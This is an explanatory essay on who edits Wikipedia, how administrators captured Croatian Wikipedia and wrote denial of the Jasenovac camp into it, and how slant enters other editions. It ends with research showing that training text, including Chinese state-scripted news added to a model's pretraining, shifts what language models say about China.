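| English | 35,000–40,000 a month (2023) | 1.5 billion | 23–27 |
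| Spanish | About 17,000 | 500 million | 34 |
| Greenlandic | 1 or 2 over two decades | 60,000 | 17–33 |

The Spanish figure comes from *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia*, which describes it as a count of registered editors, but the figure probably includes only active ones, because many more people have accounts. The Greenlandic figure is the number of Greenlandic users who contributed before the edition closed. Because the rows use different definitions of an editor, small differences between them are not meaningful.

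The editing rates are much the same, although one encyclopedia has tens of thousands of editors, another has many thousands, and the third has almost none. The rate shows how willing or able speakers are to edit, but whether an edition has enough people to check one another depends on the absolute number. Even at ten times the English editing rate, Greenlandic would have had only about fifteen editors.

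The rate also depends on who counts as a speaker. Counting only the roughly 400 million people who speak English as a first language would raise the English rate to about 90 per million. But many editors of the English edition learned the language at school, so this would compare them with a population they don't belong to.

### Where editors live

An editor's location is more directly relevant to contested history than their gender or age, because countries teach different accounts of the same events. English Wikipedia's editors come from many countries, but unevenly. Baker and Al Sawadi collected public information about the most active editors of 80 English articles, half on quiet topics and half on controversial ones. Where they could establish a location, 67.9% of their 800 observations were of editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. That group excludes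 India, Nigeria and the Philippines, which have very large numbers of English speakers. An editor active on several articles counts several times, and the method depends on what people choose to disclose.

Editing activity also varies among rich countries. *Cultural Anthropology through the Lens of Wikipedia* (2015) gives 1.4 million monthly edits to the English edition from the United States and 486,000 from the United Kingdom. That is about 4,500 edits per million inhabitants for the United States and 7,800 for the United Kingdom. If British and American accounts of a war conflicted, population alone would not decide which one prevailed.

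Spanish Wikipedia draws editors from Spain, Colombia and Mexico, and has very active groups in Chile and Argentina. Its editors include people from a former colonial power and from countries that fought it for independence. Articles about those wars face scrutiny from readers on both sides, which does not happen in an edition whose speakers live almost entirely in one state.

Where editors live may also be changing. An older Economist article, *Wikipedia's future lies in poorer countries*, reported that the number of volunteers had levelled off in the West and was growing fast in Asia and Africa. New editors there would widen the range of viewpoints in the English or French editions, but a small edition might still have editors from only one country.

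The Chinese edition shows the clearest gap between where editors and speakers live. Most Chinese speakers live on the mainland, but China blocks Wikipedia, and much of the editing comes from Hong Kong and Taiwan. The 2015 paper suggests that Chinese censors may also edit it, because communist heroes rank so highly in the edition. This is weak evidence, since editors who grew up on the mainland and learned about those heroes at school could produce the same pattern.

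The block matters for training because models also learn from state-controlled text. In the Chinese web collection described earlier, documents matching state-coordinated media far outnumbered Wikipedia's. The state-coordinated documents carry the mainland government's account, and people living outside that government's direct control wrote much of Chinese Wikipedia. Neither source is a representative sample of what mainland speakers would write if they could edit freely.

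Emigrants make counts of editors by country harder to interpret. Someone in Toronto who edits in a first language from another country may be a political exile, a nationalist or a person who misses using the language, and their location doesn't show which. If the home government restricts the internet, emigrants may be the only group able to write freely, and for that reason they may also lean towards the government's opponents. Researchers would need to know where editors grew up and went to school, as well as where they connect from now.

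### What little researchers know about editors' politics

Most editors use pseudonyms and don't state their politics, so researchers usually infer them from the articles people edit. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017) scored English-edition editors from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text they contributed to "conservative" and to "liberal" articles. It checked the scores against 118 survey replies. The scores were widely spread, with smaller peaks towards both ends.

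The more editors an article had, the closer their average score was to zero. Part of this pattern is arithmetic rather than evidence that large groups are neutral. The paper reports a variance of 0.04, so a typical editor's score is about 0.2 from the average. If editors arrived at random, the average of four of them would typically be off by 0.1, and the average of 100 by only 0.02. A larger group's average therefore tends to be closer to the average of the people available to edit, which may be near the middle in American politics. In Ostrel's edition, where nearly everyone learned the same history at school, adding editors would bring the group's average closer to the school version.

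The topics people edit are also an unreliable guide to their politics. *Jointly they edit* (2012) examined editors of the English edition who declared themselves Democrats or Republicans. Of the 100 articles edited by the most Democrats, 15 were on liberal subjects and 15 on conservative ones, so a method that relied on topics alone would place the Democrats in the centre. The equivalent articles for Republicans included 17 on conservative subjects and 7 on liberal ones. People edit articles about their opponents, sometimes to criticise them and sometimes to correct a mistake. *Wikipedia and Westminster* found that editors tended to specialise in one British party's politicians, but someone who edits only Conservative politicians' pages could be a supporter or a persistent critic.

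Johnson and colleagues reach a similar view from studies that compared people's editing with their stated beliefs. They report that the topics people edit are only weakly related to their ideology. Editors' own statements about their politics are also hard to generalize from, because editors who announce their politics on their user pages differ from other registered users. A survey of the general public reaches few editors, and editors vary enormously in how much they write.

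The 2023 banner survey asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). In Bayer's tabulation, more people placed themselves left of centre than right, although a substantial group chose 10, and 11.7% of those who answered said the distinction meant nothing to them. The respondents were Wikipedia users in eight languages, most of them presumably readers rather than editors, and the results are unweighted. They therefore can't show that editors lean left, either overall or in a particular edition.

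Even an accurate left–right score for editors would be of limited use for contested history. The studies of editing behaviour described above concern American or British parties, which disagree more about taxes and immigration than about who started a war with a neighbour. In many countries, the left and the right accept the same national account of such a war. Two editors from opposite ends of the scale could disagree about economic policy and still both write "the liberation of Ostrel". A more useful survey would ask editors and a representative sample of speakers what they call the same events and whom they hold responsible.

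## How does a small group's view of history come to dominate an encyclopedia?

Croatian Wikipedia is the best-known example of a small group taking over a language edition. From about 2011 to 2020, a few administrators controlled it and filled many of its articles on twentieth-century history with the views of the Croatian far right. In a June 2021 assessment, the Wikimedia Foundation called this "project capture", meaning that an organised, like-minded group takes over an edition's administration. History articles can also become slanted without a takeover, when editors who follow the rules rely on similar sources and share assumptions about what matters.

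### How the administrators took control

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian understand one another, and many linguists treat the three as varieties of one language, Serbo-Croatian, though some speakers reject that name. Wikipedia opened a Serbo-Croatian edition in January 2002, and separate Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian editions followed between December 2002 and February 2003. The outside expert who wrote the Foundation's assessment thought this split did lasting harm because it let editors sort themselves by viewpoint, which left each new edition with fewer people who might object to a nationalist account.

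*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews with editors to reconstruct how control of the Croatian Wikipedia changed hands. The founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. According to one interviewee, the leader of this group wanted to "rule Wikipedia".

Control of an edition depends on a few special permissions. Bureaucrats can appoint and remove administrators. Checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them detect sockpuppets (accounts one person uses to pose as several people). For a time, the group's leader was almost the only active bureaucrat on the Croatian edition. A second leader brought in friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated account data. The group settled its positions in private chats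 and then presented them on the site as a consensus.

These permissions reinforced one another. Friendly checkusers made it safer to use sockpuppets in elections, which put more of the group's allies in administrator positions. Those administrators then blocked opponents who would have voted against them next time. Investigators eventually linked about 80 sockpuppets to one administrator, Kubura. In 2014 only about 150 people made more than five edits a month to the edition, and fewer than two dozen made more than 100, so 20 false accounts could have decided a vote.

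### How they silenced dissenters

GregorB, a Wikipedia editor, described a dispute over the article on anti-fascism in an opinion article for The Signpost (2019). In August 2013 someone without an account added a sentence copied from a far-right website, typos included. It equated modern anti-fascism with communism, genocide and "genetic, spiritual, moral, and creative disorder". One editor repeatedly removed the sentence and another kept restoring it. An administrator then locked the article with the sentence still in it, and later corrected one of its typos. The sentence stayed for weeks, until a national newspaper wrote about it. The editor who had tried to remove it was blocked indefinitely, and the blocking administrator listed that removal among the reasons.

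Another editor changed the description of Josip Broz Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, from "dictator" to "autocrat" and cited a source. An administrator blocked the editor for 30 days for "vandalism", arguing that a true statement can mislead if it replaces a more important one. That argument describes framing fairly, but the administrators did not apply it to Ante Pavelić, who led the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled a Nazi puppet state in Croatia from 1941 to 1945. His article's introduction described him only as the movement's founder and leader, and administrators undid some attempts to add "fascist" or "war criminal".

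Dissenters had nowhere within the edition to appeal. When one editor filed a formal complaint against two administrators, one of the two deleted it and blocked the editor indefinitely. Many opponents left, some for the Serbo-Croatian edition. By 2019, in GregorB's view, no opposition remained and only outside intervention could change anything.

### How Jasenovac became a "collection and labor camp"

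The Ustaše ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac, where more than 83,000 people died, most of them Serbs, Roma and Jews. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp".

Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, reported the change as it happened. The article's main term was *sabirni logor*, or "collection camp", which administrators defended partly by saying that the Ustaše had used it themselves. For some time the article also used "concentration camp" and "extermination camp", but in about August 2018 administrators replaced these with "labour camp", which a recent book by Igor Vukić had popularised. Vukić belonged to an association that claimed about 1,500 people had died at Jasenovac under the Ustaše, mostly from illness.

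The article's sources mattered as much as its terms. Editors used Vukić's book as a main source, but they cited newspaper reviews of it and gave no page numbers. They also used the claims of Roman Leljak, a self-described archive researcher, that 18,600 people had passed through the camp and 1,654 had died, about 2% of the established death toll. According to Kharazian and colleagues, the article gave equal weight to estimates from academics and known denialists. This breaks the rule on due weight, because Leljak's figure has almost no support in reliable sources. An editor who objected to the figure was blocked for 30 days.

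The slant was concentrated in certain subjects. In 2011, 24 experts reviewed 250 randomly chosen Croatian Wikipedia articles alongside their counterparts in the national encyclopedia. They rated 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral and 2% not neutral, compared with 98% and 0% for the national encyclopedia. The review took place early in the period when the group controlled the edition, and the worst examples date from later. Still, it shows that a random sample can make an edition look sound, because most articles in any encyclopedia cover subjects such as rivers, chemistry and football.

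### How the group lost control

Editors had complained since about 2007, but publicity did little for years. In September 2013, after the newspaper reports, Croatia's education minister urged students to use other sources, including the English edition. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, took an interest that year, but the administrators stayed in place. Public discussions on Meta-Wiki, where editors from all the Wikimedia projects debate common problems, also failed to remove them.

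The breakthrough was evidence of sockpuppets. According to Smallbones's *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021), a Meta-Wiki discussion led to Kubura's ban from every Wikimedia project in November 2020. Other members of the group lost their administrative rights by March 2021. Kharazian and colleagues give most of the credit to volunteers, whereas The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* presents the ban as the Foundation's decision. The dates support crediting the volunteers rather than the assessment, whose author began work only in February 2021, three months after the ban.

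Editors have since rewritten many of the articles, and one Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that "you can actually work now" on the edition. But web archives still hold the old versions, and FineWeb2's snapshots cover most of the years when the edition was captured. A copy of the Jasenovac article from 2019 and one from 2023 could teach a model opposite things about what the camp was.

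### Why the Croatian edition and not the Serbian one?

Size is the obvious explanation, since a few people can dominate a small edition more easily than a large one. Kharazian and colleagues give monthly averages since 2016 for the four related editions:

| Edition | Articles | Active editors a month | Readers' devices a month | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million | No |
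| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million | Yes |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million | No |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million | No |

Small size alone does not explain why the Croatian edition was captured, since the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions each have less than a quarter as many editors and were not captured first. The Serbian edition has more editors than the Croatian, but Serbian also has more native speakers (7.3 million against 4.9 million), so the difference per million speakers is small, at about 44 editors for Serbian and 37 for Croatian. Part of that difference is a result of the capture, because the Croatian edition's administrators blocked some editors and drove others away.

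Kharazian and colleagues propose that capture becomes likely when three conditions coincide.

A small group will take over an edition only if it is worth controlling. The Croatian and Serbian editions both had many readers and a close connection to national identity. The Bosnian edition had a much smaller audience. The Serbo-Croatian edition had more than twice as many articles as the Croatian one, but one editor said that nobody calls the language they speak Serbo-Croatian, and another called the edition a place for "outcasts", so a nationalist would gain little by controlling it.

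The edition must also have been closed to newcomers early on. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making any editor who stayed a month an administrator, and any who stayed two months a bureaucrat. This was risky because it gave power to people nobody knew well, but it prevented one circle of friends from monopolising the permissions. The Serbian edition ended up with a mix of liberals and right-wingers that one editor described as "really like 50-50". On the Croatian edition, people rose through personal ties to the group in charge.

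The last condition is that personal relationships replace written rules. The Serbian edition had a procedure for removing administrators and a policy on when they could block people. To vote in its elections, an account had to be at least three months old and have a minimum number of recent edits, which made sockpuppets harder to use. In June 2021 the Croatian edition's page on administrators still had no removal procedure, and in October 2022 its blocking policy was only a proposal. The Serbian edition also benefited from an active local association, Wikimedia Serbia. Such associations don't usually decide what articles contain, but their public work makes a takeover easier to notice.

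Kharazian and colleagues conclude that a valuable edition is at high risk if it is both closed and informal, at medium risk if it is only one of these, and at low risk if it is neither. The scheme is plausible, but they built it from the two editions it is supposed to explain. Those editions differed in both openness and formality, and the study includes no edition that was only closed or only informal, so it can't show which factor mattered more or whether either would have been enough alone. The two editions also differed in size, founders and national politics.

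The evidence is mainly 15 interviews from 2022, nearly all in English because none of the researchers spoke the local languages fluently. Five interviewees worked mainly on the Croatian edition and four on the Serbian. People who remember a success may give too much credit to their own decisions, and a founder of the Serbian edition supplied much of the account of how the Croatian one went wrong. The rules are easier to verify because old versions of the policy pages are public, and they match what the interviewees said.

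### Did the Serbian edition really escape?

A reader who commented on the study's review in *The Signpost* called the contrast "hysterical" because, in that reader's opinion, something similar had happened to the Serbian edition. *The Record* notes that the Foundation's assessment also pointed to possible far-right editing there. In March 2026 an administrator of the Serbian edition was banned from all Wikimedia projects, and other editors began drafting an open letter to the Foundation. *The Signpost* lacked the capacity to investigate, so the ban is weak evidence for or against the reader's opinion.

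Kharazian and colleagues agree that all four editions contain some nationalist bias and historical revisionism. They claim that only the Croatian edition lost control of its decisions, disputes and means of holding administrators to account. The Serbian edition can therefore have slanted articles without having been captured. For a model trained on those articles, the amount of slant matters more than how it arose, but the study did not measure the amount.

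The Chinese edition poses a harder problem for the scheme. Bri and Bayer (2024), in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, point out that Chinese speakers built one edition for the mainland, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, with software that converts between character sets and a policy against treating any one region as the centre. They wonder whether a similar policy would have protected the Croatian edition. Yet the Chinese edition had its own crisis in 2021, when the Foundation took action against members of a mainland user group, citing "community capture", according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021). The Foundation's concerns included private campaigning that had put members of the group into administrators' posts, and it said that some users had been physically harmed. In that case the group gained power through elections, so openness can help an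 organised group as well as hinder one.

Other editions have had problems closer to the Croatian pattern. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, which they linked to revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. The discussion closed in July 2019 after one administrator was removed, though the volunteer overseeing it acknowledged that the problems went deeper. Kharazian and colleagues also list public reports of similar governance on the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. These accounts are mostly complaints by people involved in the disputes, and few of the editions have had an investigation comparable to the Croatian one.

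### How slant enters without a takeover

An editor who follows every rule still has to decide what to call an event, which sources to trust and how much to include.

The name often sets the scope of an article. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army took Srebrenica, a town under the protection of Dutch United Nations troops, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. International courts have ruled that this was genocide. Richard Rogers, a Dutch media scholar, compared how several Wikipedia editions presented these events in a study from 2013, which Kharazian and colleagues summarise:

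| Edition | Emphasis |
|---|---|
| Dutch | The "fall" of Srebrenica |
| English | The "massacre" that followed |
| Bosnian and Croatian | Genocide |
| Serbian (early version) | Played down the killings, followed by an edit war |

"Fall" and "massacre" are both accurate. An article about the fall naturally begins with the town's defences and the Dutch soldiers, who have long been the subject of political argument in the Netherlands, while an article about the massacre begins with the victims. "Genocide" adds a legal judgement about what the killers intended. Nobody had taken control of the Dutch edition, and a Dutch reader might never notice the choice of word, because Dutch newspapers and official inquiries also wrote about the "fall".

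The Croatian edition described Srebrenica with the term the courts had used, even though its administrators were by then denying crimes at Jasenovac. The perpetrators at Srebrenica were Bosnian Serbs, so Croatian nationalists lost nothing by describing the crime accurately. An edition can therefore be reliable about a neighbour's crimes but not about its own country's. Someone who tested the Croatian edition only on Srebrenica would overestimate its reliability.

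The Japanese edition's article on the killings by Japanese troops in Nanjing in 1937 has a title that translates as "Nanjing Incident", while the English edition uses "Nanjing Massacre". Japanese histories also commonly use "Incident", so the title alone can't show whether a small group imposed it or editors adopted the ordinary Japanese name.

Sources can produce a slant even when editors try to be fair. *Uncovering Differences in Persuasive Language in Russian versus English Wikipedia* (Li, Panasyuk and Callison-Burch, 2024) argues that people who write in English tend to cite English-language media, while those who write in Russian have easier access to Russian media. Suppose that nine of the ten histories available in the language of the invented town of Ostrel call its capture a liberation, but only half of the histories in all languages do. Under the rule on due weight, an editor who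 reads only the local language will give that view nine-tenths of the space, and one who reads everything will give it half.

Li and colleagues tried to measure the result in 22,046 pairs of Russian and English articles that linked to known Russian state-sponsored news sites. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a model judge (a language model that scores text). For each paragraph, GPT-4 answered 12 true-or-false questions about persuasive techniques, then picked out the phrases that used them. The team chose the questions because the answers agreed best with human labels on a collection of news articles. Asking GPT-4 directly worked poorly because it found persuasion nearly everywhere, even in phrases like "President Vladimir Putin of Russia".

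Russian and English articles differed most in how often they used persuasive language when the subject was close to one language's readers. The article on the Russian occupation of Kherson, a region of Ukraine, scored 0.95 in Russian and 0.65 in English. The article on a wave of Israeli-Palestinian violence in 2015 and 2016 scored 0.45 in Russian and 0.86 in English. But the scores don't show which side an article favours. An article that quotes propaganda to expose it may score as high as one that repeats it, and one of the highest-scoring Russian articles was about disinformation during the invasion. The results therefore show that editors in the two languages write about the same events with different intensity, but not that they slant their articles in opposite directions.

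Omission is harder to detect by this method, because a missing event leaves no persuasive words in the text. When an editor of the Croatian edition added a sourced mention of the wartime massacres at Glina to the history section of the town's article, an administrator removed it and locked the page. The remaining text could have been entirely correct. In an edition without such administrators, the same gap could persist simply because nobody who cared about the massacres edited the article.

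Editors also decide which subjects deserve an article. According to The Record, the Croatian group coined the term "yugocommunism" for an alleged conspiracy against the nation, and tried to add theories such as "de-Croatisation" to hundreds of articles. A theory with its own entry and links from hundreds of others looks established, and the repetition gives it more weight in a model's training.

### Small groups in large editions

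A small group can dominate a specialised subject even in a large edition, because few other people may be watching it. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a small group of editors had distorted English Wikipedia's account of the Holocaust in Poland. According to passages quoted in the encyclopedia article *Croatian Wikipedia*, they found dozens of examples that, in their view, advanced a Polish nationalist narrative, including articles that exaggerated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis or blamed Jews for their own persecution. They said editors had corrected only a handful since their essay appeared, and called on the Wikimedia Foundation to intervene as it had in Croatia.

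Several editors criticised in the essay rejected its charges. One of them, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny, replied in an academic journal that the essay contained errors and relied on the accusations of a banned user. English Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a panel of elected editors, opened a case in 2023 and barred some editors from the topic. The committee rules on conduct, not historical accuracy, so it found misconduct but did not decide whether the articles were distorted. Historians would have to check the articles against the scholarship they cite to decide that.

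Unlike in the Croatian case, nobody accused the Polish group of controlling English Wikipedia's administration, and its opponents could publish their evidence, complain and get a hearing. But the editors in these disputes knew the subject and its Polish-language sources far better than most people who might have intervened, and someone without that knowledge may be unable to tell a careful correction from a slanted one.

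The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Russian Wikipedia's article on the 2022 invasion of Ukraine might well have had "Special Military Operation", the Russian government's term, in its title. The edition decides such questions through several stages of indirect voting, but the majority ultimately sets the direction, and opponents of the war outnumbered its supporters when it began. With different participants, the same procedure could have produced the government's wording. A model trained on the edition would then have learned from that wording in the edition's most prominent article on the war.

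Russians who wanted a different account then bypassed the vote by creating Ruwiki, a website that copied the Russian edition of Wikipedia and changed its articles to conform to Russian law. In 2025 The Signpost reviewed research on "knowledge manipulation" in this copy. The owners of such a copy, known as a fork, choose who may edit it, so they don't need to capture elections. Most of a fork's text can match the original, so software that removes near-duplicates from training data might keep the altered version of an article and discard the original, or the reverse.

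### Does the make-up of the editors cause the slant?

Surveys show that editors differ from the speakers of their language, most clearly in gender, but this is not evidence that their articles are slanted. The Croatian case suggests that a slant can also affect who writes. The administrators watched for edits on subjects such as gay rights and repeatedly deleted them on technicalities of language or style, which gave editors who cared about those subjects good reason to leave. A survey taken in 2018 would have found a conservative community, partly because of the administrators' conduct.

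The best evidence that a mixture of editors helps comes from articles on American politics. In a 2018 study, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from English Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They measured slant by counting phrases that members of Congress from one party used more often than members from the other. The Wikipedia articles were more slanted overall and leaned further towards the Democrats, but those that editors had revised more often differed less from *Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, so the two encyclopedias hardly differed in slant per word.

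*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, which scored editors from liberal to conservative, found that politically mixed groups wrote better articles than like-minded ones on politics, social issues and science. The mixed groups had longer and more argumentative discussions, which may have made them consider more points of view. Kharazian and colleagues see the same benefit in the Serbian edition's division between liberals and right-wingers.

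Neither result shows that adding editors would make an account of a war more neutral. Popular articles attract both more revisions and better sources, so the revisions alone may not have reduced the slant. Article quality also covers length, structure and citations, and a well-organised article can still be one-sided. If the left and right share one account of a war, a politically mixed group might improve an article's prose without changing that account.

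Rules matter most when editors disagree. Some editors of the Croatian edition knew the scholarship on Jasenovac and tried to use it, but administrators blocked them. More editors like them would have helped only if they had also been able to vote, appeal or remove an administrator. After the group lost power, the articles changed, although the language and the national population were the same and the history books were largely the same. This is good evidence that the denial did not come from Croatian speakers in general. It can't show which change had the most effect, because the administrators, the rules and the active editors all changed within a short time.

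Sources have the most influence when editors agree. Dutch editors who had never met could all have written about the "fall" of Srebrenica after reading the same newspapers. Replacing them with other Dutch readers of those newspapers would probably have changed little. To separate the editors' influence from that of their sources, researchers could ask people from different countries to write about the same event using the same documents, then ask people from one country to write about it using different documents.

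## Does training on one group's text change what a model says?

Training on one group's text does change what a model says, at least when the group is a state that produces a great deal of text. Researchers added government-scripted news to a model's training data and found that its answers became more favourable to that government. The evidence on encyclopedias is older and less direct, and it concerns the tone of individual words more than accounts of the past.

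### Word vectors from two encyclopedias

Before chatbots, many language programs relied on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often about 300, that gives a word a position relative to other words. Software calculates these positions from a large collection of text, placing words close together if they tend to appear in similar contexts, so "purse" ends up nearer to "handbag" than to "airplane". Developers could download ready-made vectors and use them in a program without looking at the text they came from.

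Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word vectors trained on Chinese Wikipedia with word vectors trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. In 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register their real names, and every edit goes through review before publication. Entries on national leaders and other sensitive subjects may cite only government media. Some events, including the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Beijing (the "June 4th Incident"), have no entry.

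The same software had produced both sets of vectors, so any difference between them came mainly from the text. To measure the differences, Yang and Roberts compared each political word with a list of positive words and a list of negative ones:

association = (average cosine with the positive words) − (average cosine with the negative words)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size then compares the two encyclopedias over a whole group of related words:

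effect size = (average association in Baidu Baike − average association in Wikipedia) ÷ (standard deviation of the associations)

Suppose that in the Baidu Baike vectors, "democracy" has an average cosine of 0.20 with the positive words and 0.18 with the negative ones, which gives an association of 0.02. In the Wikipedia vectors, the figures are 0.22 and 0.16, which gives 0.06. If the other words for democracy show the same gap of −0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.08, the effect size is −0.5. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

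Yang and Roberts used two pairs of word lists. One contrasted stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, as Chinese propaganda often does when comparing China with Western democracies. The other came from a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. In the table, which gives some of the results, a negative number means that the Baidu Baike vectors were less favourable than the Wikipedia ones.

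| Subject | Stability or chaos | General praise or criticism | Headline test (range over three programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.08 to −0.04 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 | −0.13 to −0.04 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.01 |

The last column comes from a test of whether the vectors affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained three kinds of program to label headlines as positive or negative, training each kind twice on the same labelled headlines and changing only the vectors. With one kind of program, the two versions disagreed about a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could have the same democracy as Taiwan. The version with Wikipedia vectors labelled it positive, as human readers did, but the version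 with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative. The numbers in this column are on a different scale from the effect sizes, but their signs mean the same thing.

The two versions were about equally accurate overall. For the best-performing kind of program, the Baidu Baike version was right 82.8% of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to worry about which encyclopedia the vectors came from.

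The result for historical events is much weaker than the others. The effect of 0.14 could easily be chance, and 0.27 is small. In the headline test, two of the three programs showed no clear difference. In the third, the Baidu Baike version was slightly more negative, the opposite of what Yang and Roberts had expected.

Several features of the method could explain this. For most subjects the comparison used a group of related words, but for history it used only the names of events. One of these was the Cultural Revolution, which even the party's official history condemns, so the two encyclopedias may both describe it negatively. The method also needs a word to appear in both collections, so it misses any event that one of them leaves out. Above all, tone is a small part of framing. Two encyclopedias could describe a famine in equally negative words and still disagree about who caused it.

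Omission probably affected the results for dissidents too. They looked worse in Baidu Baike on the stability and chaos lists (−0.91) but better on the general lists (0.50). Yang and Roberts suspected that Baidu Baike had too little text about dissidents to give their names a reliable position. Of 18 dissidents, 12 had more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller.

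The comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship, as Yang and Roberts acknowledge. The encyclopedias also differ in size, in who writes for them and in what those people know. The comparison does show that differences between two encyclopedias can pass into software trained on them, whatever caused those differences. But the result may not carry over to language models, because a word vector gives each word one fixed position, whereas a language model processes the whole question, generates a full answer and goes through post-training.

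### Finding state media in training text

The fullest evidence on language models comes from *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues used five studies to trace Chinese state-coordinated media from training text to chatbots' answers, and a sixth to look for a similar pattern in 37 other countries.

The team searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection built from Common Crawl's web pages, for two sets of text. The larger set contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts written by the government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

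The method was phrase matching. Software cuts every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measures how many sequences two documents share. When no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in one document × sequences in the other)

If a scripted article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 shared 120 of them, the pair would score 0.2, which is 120 divided by the square root of 400 × 900. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants read pairs of documents to check this threshold. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

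About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about that rate, but for those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. A chatbot asked about a meeting of the party's leadership therefore draws on text in which state wording is far more common than in the collection as a whole.

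Only about 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a match doesn't mean that a state outlet published the page. Other sites had copied the wording or used the standard phrases in which Chinese officials and newspapers discuss politics. Most of the matched documents contained passages of state text rather than a complete article, and an independent page that quoted a long official statement could also match.

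The 41-to-1 ratio of state text to Chinese Wikipedia, mentioned earlier, exaggerates the gap because it counts copies of state text on any site but only Wikipedia's own pages, which made up 0.04% of the collection. When the team also used phrase matching to find Wikipedia's wording, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12 to 1. Roughly three times as many documents share Wikipedia's wording as come from its site, so counting only an edition's own pages could seriously underestimate how much of its editors' writing a model is trained on.

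### Testing what a finished model has memorised

CulturaX is open, but the training data of commercial models is secret. Researchers can still identify some of what it contains with a memorisation test, in which they give a model the first half of a distinctive passage and check whether it can supply the rest. If the model reproduces the wording closely, the passage was probably in its training data.

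Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 typical of the other pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five commercial models set to choose the most likely continuation. They then counted how many single-character changes would turn the model's ending into the real one, and divided by the length of the longer ending. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised, which meant at most seven changes when the longer ending had 20 characters.

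The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. This was at least as high as the rate for the other web phrases, many of which were boilerplate such as copyright notices.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because the phrase has only one natural ending. To test this, the team checked how web pages in CulturaX finished each opening. They found a single ending for 44% of the ordinary web phrases but only 6.5% of the state phrases. Since the state phrases were generally harder to guess, predictability is unlikely to explain the result.

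The percentages do not measure how much state media a model trained on. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, and they memorise repeated text most readily, which is why the team looked for repeated phrases. A model could also have learned a slogan from a site that criticised it. The test therefore gives good evidence that a model trained on text containing the wording, but reveals little about how the wording affected its other answers.

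### Adding the text and training again

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably included little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text, gave each copy the same brief post-training, mostly in English, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then compared each answer with that of a version that had received only the post-training.

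Comparing the three kinds of text separates the effect of government scripts from the effects of news and of Chinese in general. The table shows how each version answered one question after 64,000 training examples.

| Text added | What the comparison tests | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The starting point | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages without state wording | Whether any Chinese text has an effect | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
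| Non-scripted news from state-controlled papers, on similar topics and from the same years | Whether Chinese news has an effect | No, a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | Whether government scripts have a further effect | No, a democracy that fully reflects the people's will |

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected if the added text had made no difference. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they contained no more than about 3.3 million tokens, or a few dozen books' worth of text.

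The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so part of the 80% comes from training on more Chinese text, or more Chinese news, and only the rest is specific to the scripts. The state also controls the newspapers that published the non-scripted articles, so the gap between the two kinds of news probably understates the full effect of state control. But the team matched topics only by broad categories such as local politics, and some of the gap may come from differences in subject matter.

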